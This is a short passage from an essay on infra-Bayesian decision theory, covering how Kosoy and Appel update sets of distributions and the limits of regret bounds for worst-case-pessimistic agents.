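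Updating a set of distributions takes more care than updating one. An agent that updates each distribution separately can abandon a plan that was best at the start, as in the earlier staffing example. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by attaching two numbers to each distribution, a weight and a measure of how well the agent would have done in the histories that did not happen.

Defenders can argue that an agent that always assumes the worst need not be too timid, because it is pessimistic only about what a hypothesis leaves open. It can start with several hypotheses of varying specificity and learn from experience which ones allow it to do better. The theory then aims to bound the agent's regret relative to an agent given the right hypothesis from the start. But low regret doesn't make the agent useful if the right hypothesis is too weak. If the most specific true statement about the requests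 is that any of them could be fraudulent, even an agent given that hypothesis will ask a person every time.
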